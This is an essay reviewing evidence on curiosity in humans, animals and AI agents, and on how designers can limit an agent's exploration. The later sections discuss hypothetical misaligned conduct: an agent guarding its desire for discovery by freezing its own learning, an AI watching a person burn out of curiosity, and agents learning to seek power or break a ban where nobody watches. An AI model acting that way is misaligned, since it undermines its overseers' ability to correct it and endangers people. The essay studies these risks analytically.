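The best-known test of planning is the *horizon task*. In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014), people played a series of short games, each with two slot machines. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* describes the design in detail. Each machine's payoffs vary randomly around a fixed average that the player doesn't know. For the first four rounds, the researchers decide which machine the player uses, so that the player sees either one payoff from one machine and three from the other, or two from each. The player then chooses freely, either once or six times.

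Wilson and colleagues found that people chose the more informative machine more often when they had six choices to make than when they had one. Their choices were also more random when they had six to make. According to *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (2026), random choice can come close to the best possible performance if the amount of randomness is right, so people may explore well without calculating what each option would teach them.

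*The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, by Wang, Gerken and colleagues, uses a simpler version that makes it easy to compare people with an ideal planner. Each machine paid a fixed whole number of points, from 1 to 5. The researchers showed 40 people what one machine paid and then let them choose. People tried the other machine 70.2% of the time with two choices left, 71.7% with five and 74.2% with ten.

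An ideal planner would respond much more sharply than people did to the number of choices left. Suppose the known machine pays 4. The other pays 3 on average, and if the player tries it once and then keeps the better machine, each later choice is worth 4.2 on average. With five choices left, trying it is worth 3 + 4 × 4.2 = 19.8, slightly less than the 20 from staying with the known machine. With ten left, trying it is worth 40.8, against 40 for staying. By the same calculation, the planner always explores when the known machine pays 3 or less and never when it pays 5, so it would explore in 60% of games with two or five choices left and in 80% with ten.

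Rats did the opposite. Wang and colleagues let them choose between two feeders that dispensed up to five drops of sugar water. When the same session included games with one free choice and games with six, four rats tried the unfamiliar feeder less often in the longer games. The researchers suspected that rats explore more when their surroundings change often, as happens when games are short, but a further experiment didn't support that explanation. So not all mammals may explore more when they have more choices left.

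The horizon task can show that people plan, but it can't rule out a curiosity drive. Researchers measure exploration in the task as the difference in people's choices between long games and games with a single choice. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that this comparison removes each person's general liking or dislike for uncertain options. It would also remove a curiosity drive that was equally strong in both kinds of game.

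### News that changes nothing

To test for a curiosity drive, researchers have to offer information that has no use. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, offered such information to two macaque monkeys. On each trial, a monkey chose one of two colored targets by looking at it, then waited a few seconds for a big or a small drink of water, which were equally likely. One color brought up a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other a meaningless symbol. By Howard's formula, the informative symbol was worth nothing, because the monkey had no later choice to make. One monkey chose the informative color about 80% of the time, and the other almost always did.

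Early news might have helped the monkeys get ready to drink, so in a second experiment an informative symbol always appeared well before the water. The monkey's choice determined only whether it got the news even earlier. Both monkeys still chose the earlier news. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colors, the monkeys switched their choices.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded from 47 neurons that they presumed to release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. Dopamine neurons fire more when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse. The recorded neurons fired more when only the informative target was available and less when only the other target was. The difference was larger in the monkey with the stronger preference.

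The dopamine recordings are good evidence that the monkeys valued the information, but they don't show whether that value was innate or learned. Dopamine neurons respond in the same way to a signal that an animal has learned to associate with water, so the response to information could occur in either case.

The monkeys may have looked at the informative symbol because they enjoyed good news more than they disliked bad news, not because they wanted knowledge. Suppose the symbol for a big drink gives a monkey 3 units of pleasure and the symbol for a small drink takes away 1. Looking at the informative symbol is then worth 1 unit on average, even if the monkey doesn't mind being uncertain. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka mention an explanation of this kind. *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* presents a similar model, in which monkeys enjoy looking forward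 to a large reward. The model reproduces the results of a later experiment with the same kind of choice.

People will even pay for news they can't use. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran a lottery with an equal chance of winning 20 cents or nothing. Before learning the result, players watched five cards turn over one by one. They could choose cards whose colors revealed the result or cards with random colors. The revealing cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which players paid only if they won. Players strongly preferred the revealing cards when they were free, and sometimes chose them even at 5 cents, which lowered the lottery's average payout from 10 cents to 7.5. Across all four prices, they chose the revealing cards 44% of the time and gave up 2.9% of their possible winnings.

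Some of the paid choices could have been mistakes. To check, Bennett and colleagues compared two models that both allowed for random choices. The model in which information has only practical value fitted 3 of the 40 players best, and the model that added a dislike of prolonged uncertainty fitted the other 37 best. The researchers point out that a liking for information would predict the same choices as a dislike of uncertainty. Boredom with the random cards could also explain the choices, although players had to watch both kinds of card closely enough to respond to an occasional white X.

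*A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (2024) reports that people were willing to pay an average of 1.06 cents for information about an uncertain outcome, and 0.72 cents even when the outcome was already certain. News of a certain outcome contains zero bits, so neither the value of information nor a reward for information gain explains the 0.72 cents. A general habit of choosing informative options might explain it.

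### A brain circuit for novelty

The symbols in the monkeys' task soon became familiar, so the monkeys' preference was for news about reward, not for novelty. Research links novelty seeking to the *zona incerta*, a small region deep in the brain. In *A cell type-specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior*, Ahmadlou, Houba and colleagues (2021) let mice choose freely what to investigate. They found that certain neurons in this region were essential for a mouse's decision to investigate an object or another mouse. According to Ahmadlou, quoted in Medical Xpress (2021), increasing the region's activity made mice spend more time with other mice and new objects, compared with familiar objects and food, while silencing the neurons made investigations shorter and less thorough.

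Ogasawara, Sogukpinar and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal mechanisms of novelty seeking*, found a similar role for the zona incerta in monkeys. Four monkeys saw familiar patterns on a screen. Looking at some patterns replaced them with an object the monkey had never seen, while looking at others replaced them with a familiar object. The monkeys got the same juice whatever they did, and the new objects didn't help them get more later. All four looked sooner at the patterns that led to new objects. Many neurons in the zona incerta became active just before these eye movements, and the monkeys sought novelty less when the researchers inactivated the region.

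The dopamine neurons that responded to unexpected juice barely responded to novelty. When Ogasawara and colleagues gave monkeys a task with advance information about reward, the zona incerta didn't show the activity it had shown for new objects. So "curiosity" in monkeys probably covers at least two motives, with partly separate circuits.

In people, the reward system does seem to respond to novelty in some circumstances. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* found that people choosing between pictures to earn rewards were drawn to new ones, and that this attraction was associated with activity in the ventral striatum, an area involved in reward. The results may differ from those in monkeys because the people could have gained something from an unfamiliar picture and the monkeys couldn't, though the studies also used different species and measured brain activity in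 different ways.

A specialized circuit can be a product of learning. Literate people, for example, have a patch of cortex that responds to written words, and writing is too recent for that patch to have evolved for reading. The zona incerta is better evidence for an innate drive, because it lies beneath the cortex and plays a similar role in mice and monkeys. It also receives signals about novelty from the cortex, which is roughly what Byrnes's division of the brain into learning and steering parts would require.

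Ogasawara's monkeys had learned which familiar patterns led to new objects, and they hurried to look at those patterns. The circuit wouldn't explain this if it were only a reflex that turns animals towards new things. Novelty apparently affected what the monkeys learned to seek, as a curiosity reward would, though it's unclear how they learned it if their reward-sensitive dopamine neurons didn't respond.

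### Searching after the best reward

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct recent test in people. Participants moved through a maze of 61 pictures by clicking one of three disks under each picture. Three of the pictures paid 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. Participants knew about all three amounts and had to reach a paying picture five times. But the researchers had built the maze so that each person would almost certainly find only one paying picture, worth 2 francs for some participants, 3 for others and 4 for the rest. A set of 50 pictures off the main path followed one another at random, much like a noisy television with a channel button.

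Someone who has found 2 francs has a reason to keep looking, unlike someone who has found 4. Participants who had found less searched longer, as planning predicts. But those in the 2-franc group searched about as long in the last round as in the second, although they never found anything better. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random pictures. Not knowing the way back doesn't fully explain this, since 30 of the 57 participants could afterwards draw every link on the path to the money.

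Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four models to these choices. Three used a reward for novelty, surprise or information gain, and the fourth had no curiosity reward but started out optimistic about actions it hadn't tried. The novelty model fitted most participants best. In the last round it predicted more than 60% of their choices, compared with 33% for guessing.

This is probably the best evidence that people pursue novelty beyond its usefulness, but it doesn't rule out planning in general, because the model without a curiosity reward was only one kind of planner. In their supplement, Modirshanechi and colleagues show that the model-based part of that planner eventually stops seeking the random pictures, whatever it expects to find there. A planner with a different prior, such as a strong belief that the researchers had hidden the 4 francs very well, could search for much longer. Such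 a prior wouldn't explain the extra clicks by the 4-franc group, but that group lost only time by making them. Modirshanechi and colleagues also regard their models, which have roughly 30 parameters, as summaries of behavior that may not match how people think.

Novelty-seeking may also be a search strategy that people choose. *Novelty is not surprise* points out that if you know a reward exists but not how to reach it, going where you have been least is a natural way to look for it. If the task were to draw an accurate map, seeking uncertainty might work better. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people exploring freely tended to stay where they were learning more. A single fixed reward for novelty wouldn't explain both behaviors. People may have several drives, or they may adapt what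 they look for to the situation.

### An innate drive or a learned habit

A learned habit could explain much of the useless information-seeking in these experiments. Outside the laboratory, early news about a reward is often useful. Suppose that checking for news takes an animal 1 unit of effort, and that one check in four brings a benefit worth 10 units. An animal that always checks gains an average of 1.5 units per opportunity. It would gain 2.25 if it could tell in advance which checks were useless and skip them, but that may be hard, and always checking is still much better than never checking. Such an animal could come to value checking in general and keep doing it in an experiment where it never helps. Bennett and colleagues similarly suggest that a general preference for information may be useful to people in everyday life even if it loses them money in a lottery.

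A habit should weaken when it stops being useful. The players in Bennett's main experiment showed no significant change over 112 lotteries, which is some evidence for a drive rather than a habit. It isn't strong evidence, because an hour of lotteries may be too short to weaken a habit built over 20 years of finding information useful. The monkeys' preference appeared after a few days of training. When the colors were swapped, they switched to the one that now led to information, so they weren't just attached to a color. They could still have come to the experiment with a general habit of seeking information.

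An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate a built-in curiosity reward from the value of information. They trained rats for a long time on games in which the unfamiliar feeder was often better, then made every payout random so that the rats had nothing to learn. The rats still tried the unfamiliar feeder on their first free choice more often than they switched feeders later. Wang and colleagues suggest that the feeder's novelty may have attracted the rats, but also that the rats may have been overtrained.

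Three experiments would separate the explanations better:

| Experiment | Planning | Innate drive | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise animals where advance news never helps, then offer them the monkeys' choice | No preference | Prefer the news | No preference |
| Offer useless news to ordinary animals for many thousands of trials | Preference disappears once they know it's useless | Preference remains | Preference fades |
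| Let the same animals use the news in some games, and tell them which | Prefer it only in those games | Prefer it in all games | Prefer it in all games at first |

The upbringing experiment is the most informative, but only one of its possible results would be clear. If the animals still preferred the news, the preference couldn't be a habit learned from useful news. If they didn't, the strange upbringing might have kept an innate drive from developing normally. In the long experiment, the preference could last without any drive for information, because the monkey may continue to enjoy seeing a symbol as long as it signals a big drink. Researchers could avoid this by using news about something the animal neither likes nor dislikes.

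### From animals to machines

Even proof of an innate curiosity drive would show only that evolution used one, perhaps because of animals' particular limitations, as the optimal reward problem suggests. In *The zona incerta in control of novelty seeking and investigation across species*, Monosov, Ogasawara and colleagues (2022) note that many organisms cope with uncertainty by reproducing and evolving quickly. Mammals can't, so each one relies on its nervous system to predict what will happen and choose a response. In their view, an important part of this ability is seeking or avoiding new objects, depending on the context, before learning whether they are valuable.

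Engineers can avoid some of these limitations, for example by copying a trained network into each new robot, so a mammal's need for a curiosity drive is weak evidence that such a robot needs one. It is better evidence about an agent that starts with random parameters and has to learn alone, because that agent is more like a young animal. Even then, such an agent might plan well enough to do without the drive.

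Machines could also help explain the animal results, because researchers can control a machine's rewards and everything it has experienced. They could train networks with memory on thousands of tasks, using task reward alone. Advance news would help the network choose in some tasks and be useless in others. Looking at the news would always carry a small penalty, so training would discourage looking where the news didn't help. The researchers would then give the trained networks the monkeys' choice, in a setting none of the networks had seen before.

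If the networks chose the useless news, and did so more often when news had usually been helpful in training, animals could have learned the same preference without an innate drive. If the networks reliably ignored it, a learned habit would be a less likely explanation for the monkeys' behavior. The researchers should also vary how clearly the training tasks indicate whether news will be useful. A network should learn to look only when news helps if the indications are clear, but it may learn to look every time if they aren't.

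## Limiting an agent that has a curiosity reward

An AI with a curiosity reward might give up things that matter to other people, whereas the lottery players who paid for useless news lost only a little of their own money. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that could save him from a burning house. The AI cares about his welfare, but it is also curious about what people say and do when they are on fire, so it is torn about whether to help.

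Byrnes thinks a curiosity reward makes an AI harder to align with human interests, even if the AI needs one to become capable. Someone had suggested to Byrnes that curiosity would make an AI better at rescues, because a curious AI would consider more ways of getting people out. Byrnes replied that considering more options helps only if the AI is trying to rescue people.

The conflict arises because the agent adds its curiosity reward, weighted by η, to its task reward. Suppose a rescue earns the agent a task reward of 10, and watching the fire instead would give it 20 bits of information. If each bit earns η, the agent will watch whenever η is above 0.5. Designers could choose a smaller weight, but they can't know how much information every future situation will offer. Rare events tend to be the most informative, so a weight that causes no trouble in ordinary work might be too large in an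 emergency.

### A reward that designers can delete

One advantage of a curiosity reward for designers who want to limit exploration is that it is a separate term in the reward function. They can record how much of the agent's reward comes from it, reduce its weight, or delete it. An agent that learned to explore from task reward alone, like Rentschler and Roberts's, has no such term.

Byrnes thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI could lose its curiosity reward without losing any ability, because it would still seek information as a means to an end. Byrnes has sometimes read an extremely boring book because it might help with something important. Curiosity was a reason to put the book down, since almost anything else would have been more interesting.

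The other person in the discussion objected that situations change, and that an AI without curiosity might fail to change its plan because it didn't notice a nearby fire hose or that the floor was getting hot. Byrnes compared this to claiming that a chess program needs a built-in drive to protect its queen because it might otherwise protect the queen too little in an unfamiliar position. AlphaZero plays very well without such a drive, and Byrnes thinks an AI could likewise learn from experience when to look around. If people could see that the AI was failing to update its plans, a smart enough AI could see this too and correct it.

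The AlphaZero analogy works as a reply to the claim that only a built-in drive could make an AI look around, but it is weaker evidence that an AI will learn to look around enough. AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess and could play millions of practice games, each with a clear result. An AI acting in the world can't be given exact rules for it, and it can't practice in millions of real burning houses.

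Byrnes is probably right about obvious failures, but a failure to look for something often isn't obvious. A chess program that loses its queen can detect that it is gone, but an AI that never looks for a fire hose may never find out that there was one, and might attribute the failed rescue to the fire. Certainty-equivalent planners have this problem when they underestimate an option and never try it.

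An AI could learn from thousands of ordinary tasks that checking its surroundings is useful, and then do the same in a burning house without having trained on fires. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 give this some support, since the model had to discover the rules of each game and was told only to win. But it is clear when a player has won a game, and a bad move does no lasting harm outside it.

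### What deletion changes in three kinds of agent

Deleting a curiosity reward from an agent's code may not change what the agent does, because the effect depends on how the agent uses reward. *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design* uses AlphaZero to show how much a small change in the reward can matter. Swapping AlphaZero's rewards for winning and losing would change what further training produces, but a copy that had already finished training would keep playing to win.

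Some agents stop learning after training and choose actions with a fixed policy, a network whose parameters no longer change. The network doesn't use the reward function, so deleting the curiosity reward has no effect. If training made a robot open every unfamiliar door, the robot will keep opening them.

*Learned values.* Other agents choose actions using learned estimates of how much reward will follow. Deleting the curiosity reward changes their behavior only as they update those estimates. Suppose a robot has learned to value opening an unfamiliar door at 1, entirely because of its curiosity reward, and values working at 0.3. After the deletion, each door it opens yields no reward and lowers the estimate by 10%. The robot will open 12 more doors before it prefers to work. If each door lowers the estimate by only 1%, it will open 120.

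A planner that consults the reward function predicts the results of its possible actions and calculates the reward for each. If the designers delete the curiosity reward, the agent leaves it out the next time it plans. A robot that opened doors out of curiosity would immediately stop opening them, unless it expected to find something useful behind them.

Kool (2018) describes the same contrast between stored values, which an agent has to relearn through experience when its task changes, and an internal model, which it can modify locally. Psychologists test for this difference by training a rat to press a lever for food, making it ill after it eats that food, and then seeing whether it still presses the lever when no food comes out. A rat that presses from habit should continue, while one that considers what the lever produces should stop.

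A model-based agent may not respond immediately when its curiosity reward is deleted. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes a hypothetical brain-like AI with two learning processes. One improves its model of the world, and the other gradually adjusts its desires to match the reward function. The AI uses the model to predict what a plan will lead to, but judges the plan by its learned desires. Deleting its curiosity reward would therefore change its behavior only as it relearned those desires, even though it is an excellent planner. Other planners calculate reward for a limited number of steps and use a learned estimate for everything beyond. Deletion would change the calculated reward immediately and the learned estimate slowly.

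### How a learned taste can outlast its reward

Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, tested what happens when designers switch off a curiosity reward. Their agents learned to drive a taxi in a small grid, where they had to pick up a passenger and drop the passenger off at the right place. One agent added its curiosity reward to its task reward and learned a single set of values from the total. Another learned task values Q and exploration values U separately, and chose the action with the highest

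Q(s, a) + κ U(s, a)

Setting κ to zero makes this agent act on its task values alone. The researchers stopped exploration once an agent had scored above 0.1 in five test episodes in a row. Afterwards, the agent with separate values averaged 0.08, while the agent with combined values averaged −33.26. Each wrong pick-up or drop-off lowers the score by only 0.1, so an average that low implies hundreds of them.

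A similar test with an agent walking along a cliff shows why this result needs careful interpretation. Morere and Ramos switched off the curiosity reward and stopped the agent's learning at the same time, so the agent with combined values could not relearn. Their curiosity reward was a penalty of 1 for repeating an action in the same place. During learning, this penalty kept lowering the value of whatever the agent had just done, so it moved on. With its values frozen, it probably repeated the same few moves. The experiment is good evidence that curiosity remains in an agent's learned values after the curiosity reward is removed, but it doesn't show how quickly further learning would remove it.

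Relearning might also be uneven. A robot that has opened many doors without reward may still place a high value on watching a fire, because it hasn't seen one since the deletion. The more the robot generalizes from doors to fires, the lower that value will be. Designers could easily miss the problem if they test the robot only in familiar buildings.

A capable agent might even try to keep its desire for discovery. Byrnes argues that an AI with desires about the distant future will by default want to keep those desires, because a future version with different ones would not work towards the same ends. Similarly, a person leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. Byrnes considers this tendency strong but not universal, since people often welcome changes in their desires.

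One way to protect a desire is to avoid experiences that would change it, as Byrnes does by never smoking. This wouldn't work well for a desire to explore, because the experiences that weaken it are unrewarded explorations, and an agent that avoided them would already be doing what its designers wanted. The agent could instead interfere with its learning, for example by setting the rate at which its desires change to zero.

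Designers might limit changes to an AI's desires to keep it from learning to exploit mistakes in its reward function, an approach Byrnes considers. But if they did so before the AI had lost its taste for discovery, the AI would keep it. To avoid this, they would have to delete the curiosity reward, let the AI relearn, and only then limit further changes.

A cleaner solution is to train a new agent that never receives the curiosity reward. In *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) let a curious agent explore, stored its experience, and trained a second agent from scratch on that data with task reward alone. On two simulated walking tasks with rare rewards, the curious agents reached the goal 27.5% of the time, and the agents trained on their data reached it 73% of the time.

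To find out whether the fresh start alone explained such gains, the researchers also retrained an agent on the same kind of data but kept the curiosity reward. It did substantially worse, so removing the reward mattered. The method requires a second round of training and a learning algorithm that makes pessimistic estimates for actions missing from the data. An ordinary algorithm that Mark and colleagues tried overestimated its future rewards enormously and learned nothing useful.

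Designers can avoid retraining if they plan from the start for removing the curiosity reward. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, note that curious behavior becomes part of an agent's value estimates and "cannot be easily turned off". They train one network to estimate values for several weights on the curiosity reward, including zero. The agent can explore using the higher weights and later act on the values for a weight of zero. Like Morere and Ramos's separate values, this lets designers change the agent's curiosity with immediate effect.

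### Rewards that shrink as the agent learns

Designers may not have to delete a curiosity reward if it disappears by itself. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that a reward for information gain does so under fairly mild conditions. In practice, the agent can estimate its expected information gain by training several models and measuring how much they disagree:

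r_curiosity = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

Here H is the uncertainty of a prediction. Suppose one of a robot's models gives a 90% chance that a closet light is on, and another gives 10%. Their average, 50%, has an uncertainty of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has 0.47 bits. The robot earns the difference, 0.53 bits, for looking. After enough visits both models predict 90%, and the reward is zero, although the light will still sometimes be off. For a television that shows fair coin tosses, both models predict 50%, and the robot earns nothing for watching.

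As the curiosity reward shrinks, the agent's values approach those it would have with task reward alone. The paper tested this on a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, with more randomness at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. The reward for information gain fell towards zero as the car's models improved. Prediction error and overall uncertainty leveled off well above zero, as they would in front of the noisy television. Planners rewarded for information gain reached the top in 18 of 20 runs, and planners rewarded for overall uncertainty did so in 8.

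The proof concerns what happens eventually, and that can take a very long time. For one common kind of model, after n observations the reward shrinks in proportion to

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where d is the number of quantities that describe the situation and the action, and α measures how smoothly the results vary with them. If α is 1 and there are two quantities, halving the reward takes 16 times as much data. With ten quantities, it takes 4,096 times as much. An agent that chooses its observations well may do better than this, but a household robot has to keep track of far more than ten quantities.

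Mark and colleagues found that curiosity rewards can stay high throughout training. They used random network distillation, which rewards unfamiliar observations, and the reward didn't reach zero in either of the two tasks they checked. It increased in a maze with a four-legged robot. They also constructed an example in which an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 5/√(n + 1) for an action it has already taken n times in the same place. An action it has taken 24 times still earns as much as the goal. The agent explored widely, but under the policy that earned the most total reward, it didn't try to reach the goal.

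The total reward can also grow without limit even as each reward shrinks toward zero. For example, a bonus of 1/√N for the Nth visit to a place adds up to about 2,000 over a million visits. By contrast, the total information gain an agent can expect is limited by how much it doesn't know at the start. Empowerment doesn't shrink at all in Viteri and colleagues' machine with the alarm. As long as the display is running, an agent earns an average of half a bit per step for controlling digits it already understands.

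Even a reward for information gain rises again when the agent enters new surroundings. The proof assumes that the agent keeps collecting data about one environment whose rules don't change. A robot that has learned everything about one building gets almost no reward for exploring it. When its owner moves it to another building, its models' predictions differ again about what is behind the doors, and the reward goes back up. A robot that plans ahead for this reward would also have a reason to leave the first building without being moved.

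A curiosity reward that shrinks as the agent learns is a poor safeguard in unfamiliar situations, where the reward is still large. An agent that had watched many fires would gain little information from another, but a burning house might be the first fire it had seen. Designers would also have to keep the agent from creating new situations in order to learn from them.

Some designers prevent the reward from disappearing, because a place can be worth revisiting after it stops being new. The agent in *Never Give Up* keeps a memory of what it has seen in the current episode and earns more for observations unlike those in memory. The memory starts each episode empty, so familiar places become rewarding again. This agent was the first to score above zero in Pitfall! without demonstrations or hand-designed features, averaging 8,400 points. Random network distillation had failed at that game, which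 suggests that making curiosity easier to limit can sometimes reduce an agent's ability.

### What the agent still has reason to explore

Suppose the designers have deleted the curiosity reward and no learned taste for novelty remains. Whether the agent explores now depends on three quantities: the task reward c that it gives up by exploring, the value v of the information for its task, and the curiosity reward b that it used to receive. A planner that estimates these correctly explored before the deletion if

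v + b > c

and explores afterwards if v > c. Deletion therefore stops only the exploration that was worth less to the task than it cost. This is *surplus exploration*. The rest is *task-justified exploration*, and the planner continues with it.

In the earlier choice between a safe option and an unknown one, an ideal planner with a curiosity reward of 0.2 for the first try chooses the unknown option no matter how few steps are left. After the reward is deleted, the planner chooses the safe option when three or fewer steps are left, but still tries the unknown one when four are left.

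Deleting the curiosity reward can make a weaker agent explore too little. Without the reward, a planner that looks only one step ahead chooses the safe option even with four steps left, when exploring would be better. Designers could test whether an agent still needs its curiosity reward by deleting the reward from a copy of the agent, giving the copy time to relearn if it acts on learned values, and comparing the two on unfamiliar tasks where information is useful. If the copy did worse, the agent would still need the reward or some other help in valuing information.

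For a capable agent, surplus exploration may be a small part of its total exploration. Longer and more ambitious tasks give the agent more opportunities to use what it learns, so more of its exploration is worth doing for the task alone. For example, an AI trying to invent a better solar cell could have reason to run a dangerous experiment even without a curiosity reward.

The same is true in the burning house. Without a curiosity reward, an AI whose only task is to rescue Byrnes has no reason to stand and watch. But an AI whose task is to design better escape routes needs to know how people behave in a real fire. If its task reward doesn't count harm to the people it studies, deleting its curiosity reward wouldn't make it help.

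## Limiting exploration that serves a goal

An agent that explores only for the sake of its task stops when exploring further would set the task back more than the information would help. Nobody has to choose a weight for curiosity or a date for exploration to end.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of such an agent permanently giving up on exploring. The agent has two buttons. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown moment and 1 at every press after that. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the second button works from the start and a 50% chance that it never will, and each later reward counts 90% as much as the one before. Pressing the second button once at the start is worth an average of 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never pressing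 it, so the agent tries it. But suppose the agent presses it at step 100 and gets nothing. The chance that the button will ever work is now below 1%, and another press is worth at most 0.455. The agent never presses it again, although it can't be sure that the button is broken.

The agent can choose when to stop exploring only as well as its estimates allow. Like the AI that designs escape routes, it accounts only for costs that its reward function includes.

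### No term to delete

Exploration that serves a goal has no separate term in the reward function, so designers can't reduce it by lowering that term's weight. The agent explores to earn the same reward that makes it do its job. Changing the agent's job doesn't help much either, since almost any goal makes some information useful.

This is a case of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that certain intermediate aims, such as staying alive or acquiring resources, help with a very wide range of final goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 conclusion that many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue such aims. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that acquiring information is one of these aims. Its argument is closely related to Good's theorem about free information. The paper accepts that information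 is almost never free, but defends the result as a useful idealization, like theorems about infinitely repeated games.

The claim is also weaker than it sounds, because it is only that most agents will want some information, without specifying which or how much. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the same objection about power. Even if agents do pursue power, it doesn't follow that they will pursue enough to threaten humanity, which needs a separate argument. Similarly, a robot can want to know what is behind a door, but not enough to break the lock.

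The strength of a planning agent's incentive to gather information depends largely on the scope of its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses scope using Russell's coffee-fetching robot. Survival is useful to that robot only until the errand is done, whereas a broad goal creates intermediate aims on a much larger scale. The errand gives the robot a reason to learn which corridor leads to the kitchen. If its goal were to keep a city supplied with coffee for fifty years, it would have reason to study harvests, shipping and the people who might switch it off.

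### Horizons and charges

An ideal planner has four steps, and at each one it can choose a safe option worth 0.6 or an unknown one. It tries the unknown option because this raises its expected total reward from 2.4 to 2.433.

Shortening the horizon from four steps to three ends the exploration, because trying the unknown option is then worth 1.783 and playing safe is worth 1.8. Designers can shorten the horizon by setting a shorter task or by having the agent count only the next few rewards. The second method can reduce the total reward. A planner that never counts more than the next three rewards always plays safe and collects 600 over a thousand steps. If it had tried the unknown option ten times and then stuck with whichever option looked better, it would have collected about 668 on average. A planner limited to three rewards would also neglect every other kind of preparation that takes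 more than three steps to produce a benefit. Short horizons therefore suit small jobs much better than long projects.

A penalty for exploring is more selective. Suppose the designers subtract a one-off amount from the planner's reward the first time it tries the unknown option. With four steps left, any penalty above 0.033 makes the planner play safe. But the gain from exploring grows with the number of steps left, and can approach 0.08 per remaining step, so no fixed penalty works at every horizon. A penalty of 10, which is 300 times as large, deters the planner when 125 or fewer steps remain, but exploring is certainly worthwhile despite the penalty once 168 remain. Higher stakes also weaken the penalty. If every reward in the game were ten times as large, the designers would need ten times the penalty.

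They could instead charge for every use of the unknown option. A charge of 0.4 deters the planner at any horizon, because even an option that always yields 1 would then be no better than the safe one. But this also removes the benefit of finding an excellent option. With a charge of 0.2, the most the planner could gain from knowing the payoff falls from 0.08 to 0.02 per step, so it would still try the option if the horizon were long enough.

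Penalties for exploration work best when they reflect the resources it uses and the harm it does. If an experiment uses electricity or wakes the neighbors, penalizing the agent for this makes it explore about as much as it should. To set an arbitrary penalty meant to stop exploration, the designer has to guess how far ahead the agent plans and how much depends on what it finds.

### Answers and prohibitions

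Designers can remove a planner's reason to explore an unknown option by telling it how often that option yields a reward. The planner then has nothing left to learn about the option, however long its horizon. It also does better at its task, so this is the least disruptive control when the designers have that information.

Telling the agent the answer stops it from exploring only if someone knows the answer and the agent believes them. Suppose the designers tell the planner that an option succeeds half the time, but the planner thinks there is a 10% chance that they are only guessing. With a thousand steps left, the planner expects to lose 1 unit of reward by trying the option ten times and to gain about 4 afterwards, so it tries the option. An agent with more at stake has to be more certain of its source before it stops exploring.

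Forbidding an action limits exploration only to the extent that the ban also covers other ways of getting the same information. Suppose the designers forbid the planner to test the unknown option but allow it to use the option once it knows the payoff. Knowing the payoff is still worth 0.32 over four steps, so the planner will accept any permitted way to learn it that reduces its reward by less than that. It might watch another player or take the machine apart. Similarly, a robot that may not open doors can still look through windows.

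Forbidding the planner to use the option at all is more effective. By Howard's formula, information that can't change a choice has no value, so the planner no longer has a reason to take the machine apart. Similarly, a robot that may not take anything from private offices has no reason to search them for a battery. But most information has more than one use, and the robot might still look into an office to see whether it offers a shortcut.

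Punishing an agent when it breaks the rule may not solve this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that negative feedback for power-seeking could teach an agent to seek power discreetly, or where nobody is watching closely, because power-seeking often leads to results that earn reward. Forbidden searches have the same problem, because when the information helps with the task, an unnoticed search earns the agent more reward than no search.

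### Why an agent shouldn't try everything

All these controls assume an agent that weighs what it might learn against what it gives up. Some theorists have wanted a stronger guarantee, that an agent will eventually act as well as possible in any environment. Cohen and colleagues prove that in a dangerous world, an agent with this guarantee will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, with probability 1.

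Theorists call the guarantee *asymptotic optimality*. In every environment that a computer program could simulate, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best it could achieve from its current position has to shrink to zero. In a weaker version, only the average gap has to shrink, which is what Thompson sampling achieves. Neither version holds past mistakes against the agent, so both seem modest. But the proof shows how much exploration they require:

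1. Suppose the agent gives up on some course of action, such as climbing the outside of a building, after trying it n times.
2. Some computable environment matches the real one exactly up to that point, but rewards the next attempt with "heaven", the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it would also give up in the one with heaven. There it would be missing the best course of action, which breaks the guarantee.
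4. An agent with the guarantee must therefore keep trying every course of action for as long as it keeps getting the opportunity.
5. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, one of them eventually will. At 1% per attempt, the chance of surviving a thousand attempts is about 1 in 23,000.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that can't find any way to destroy itself must have lost much of its ability. The theorem assumes that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning no way to get close to the maximum reward forever. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

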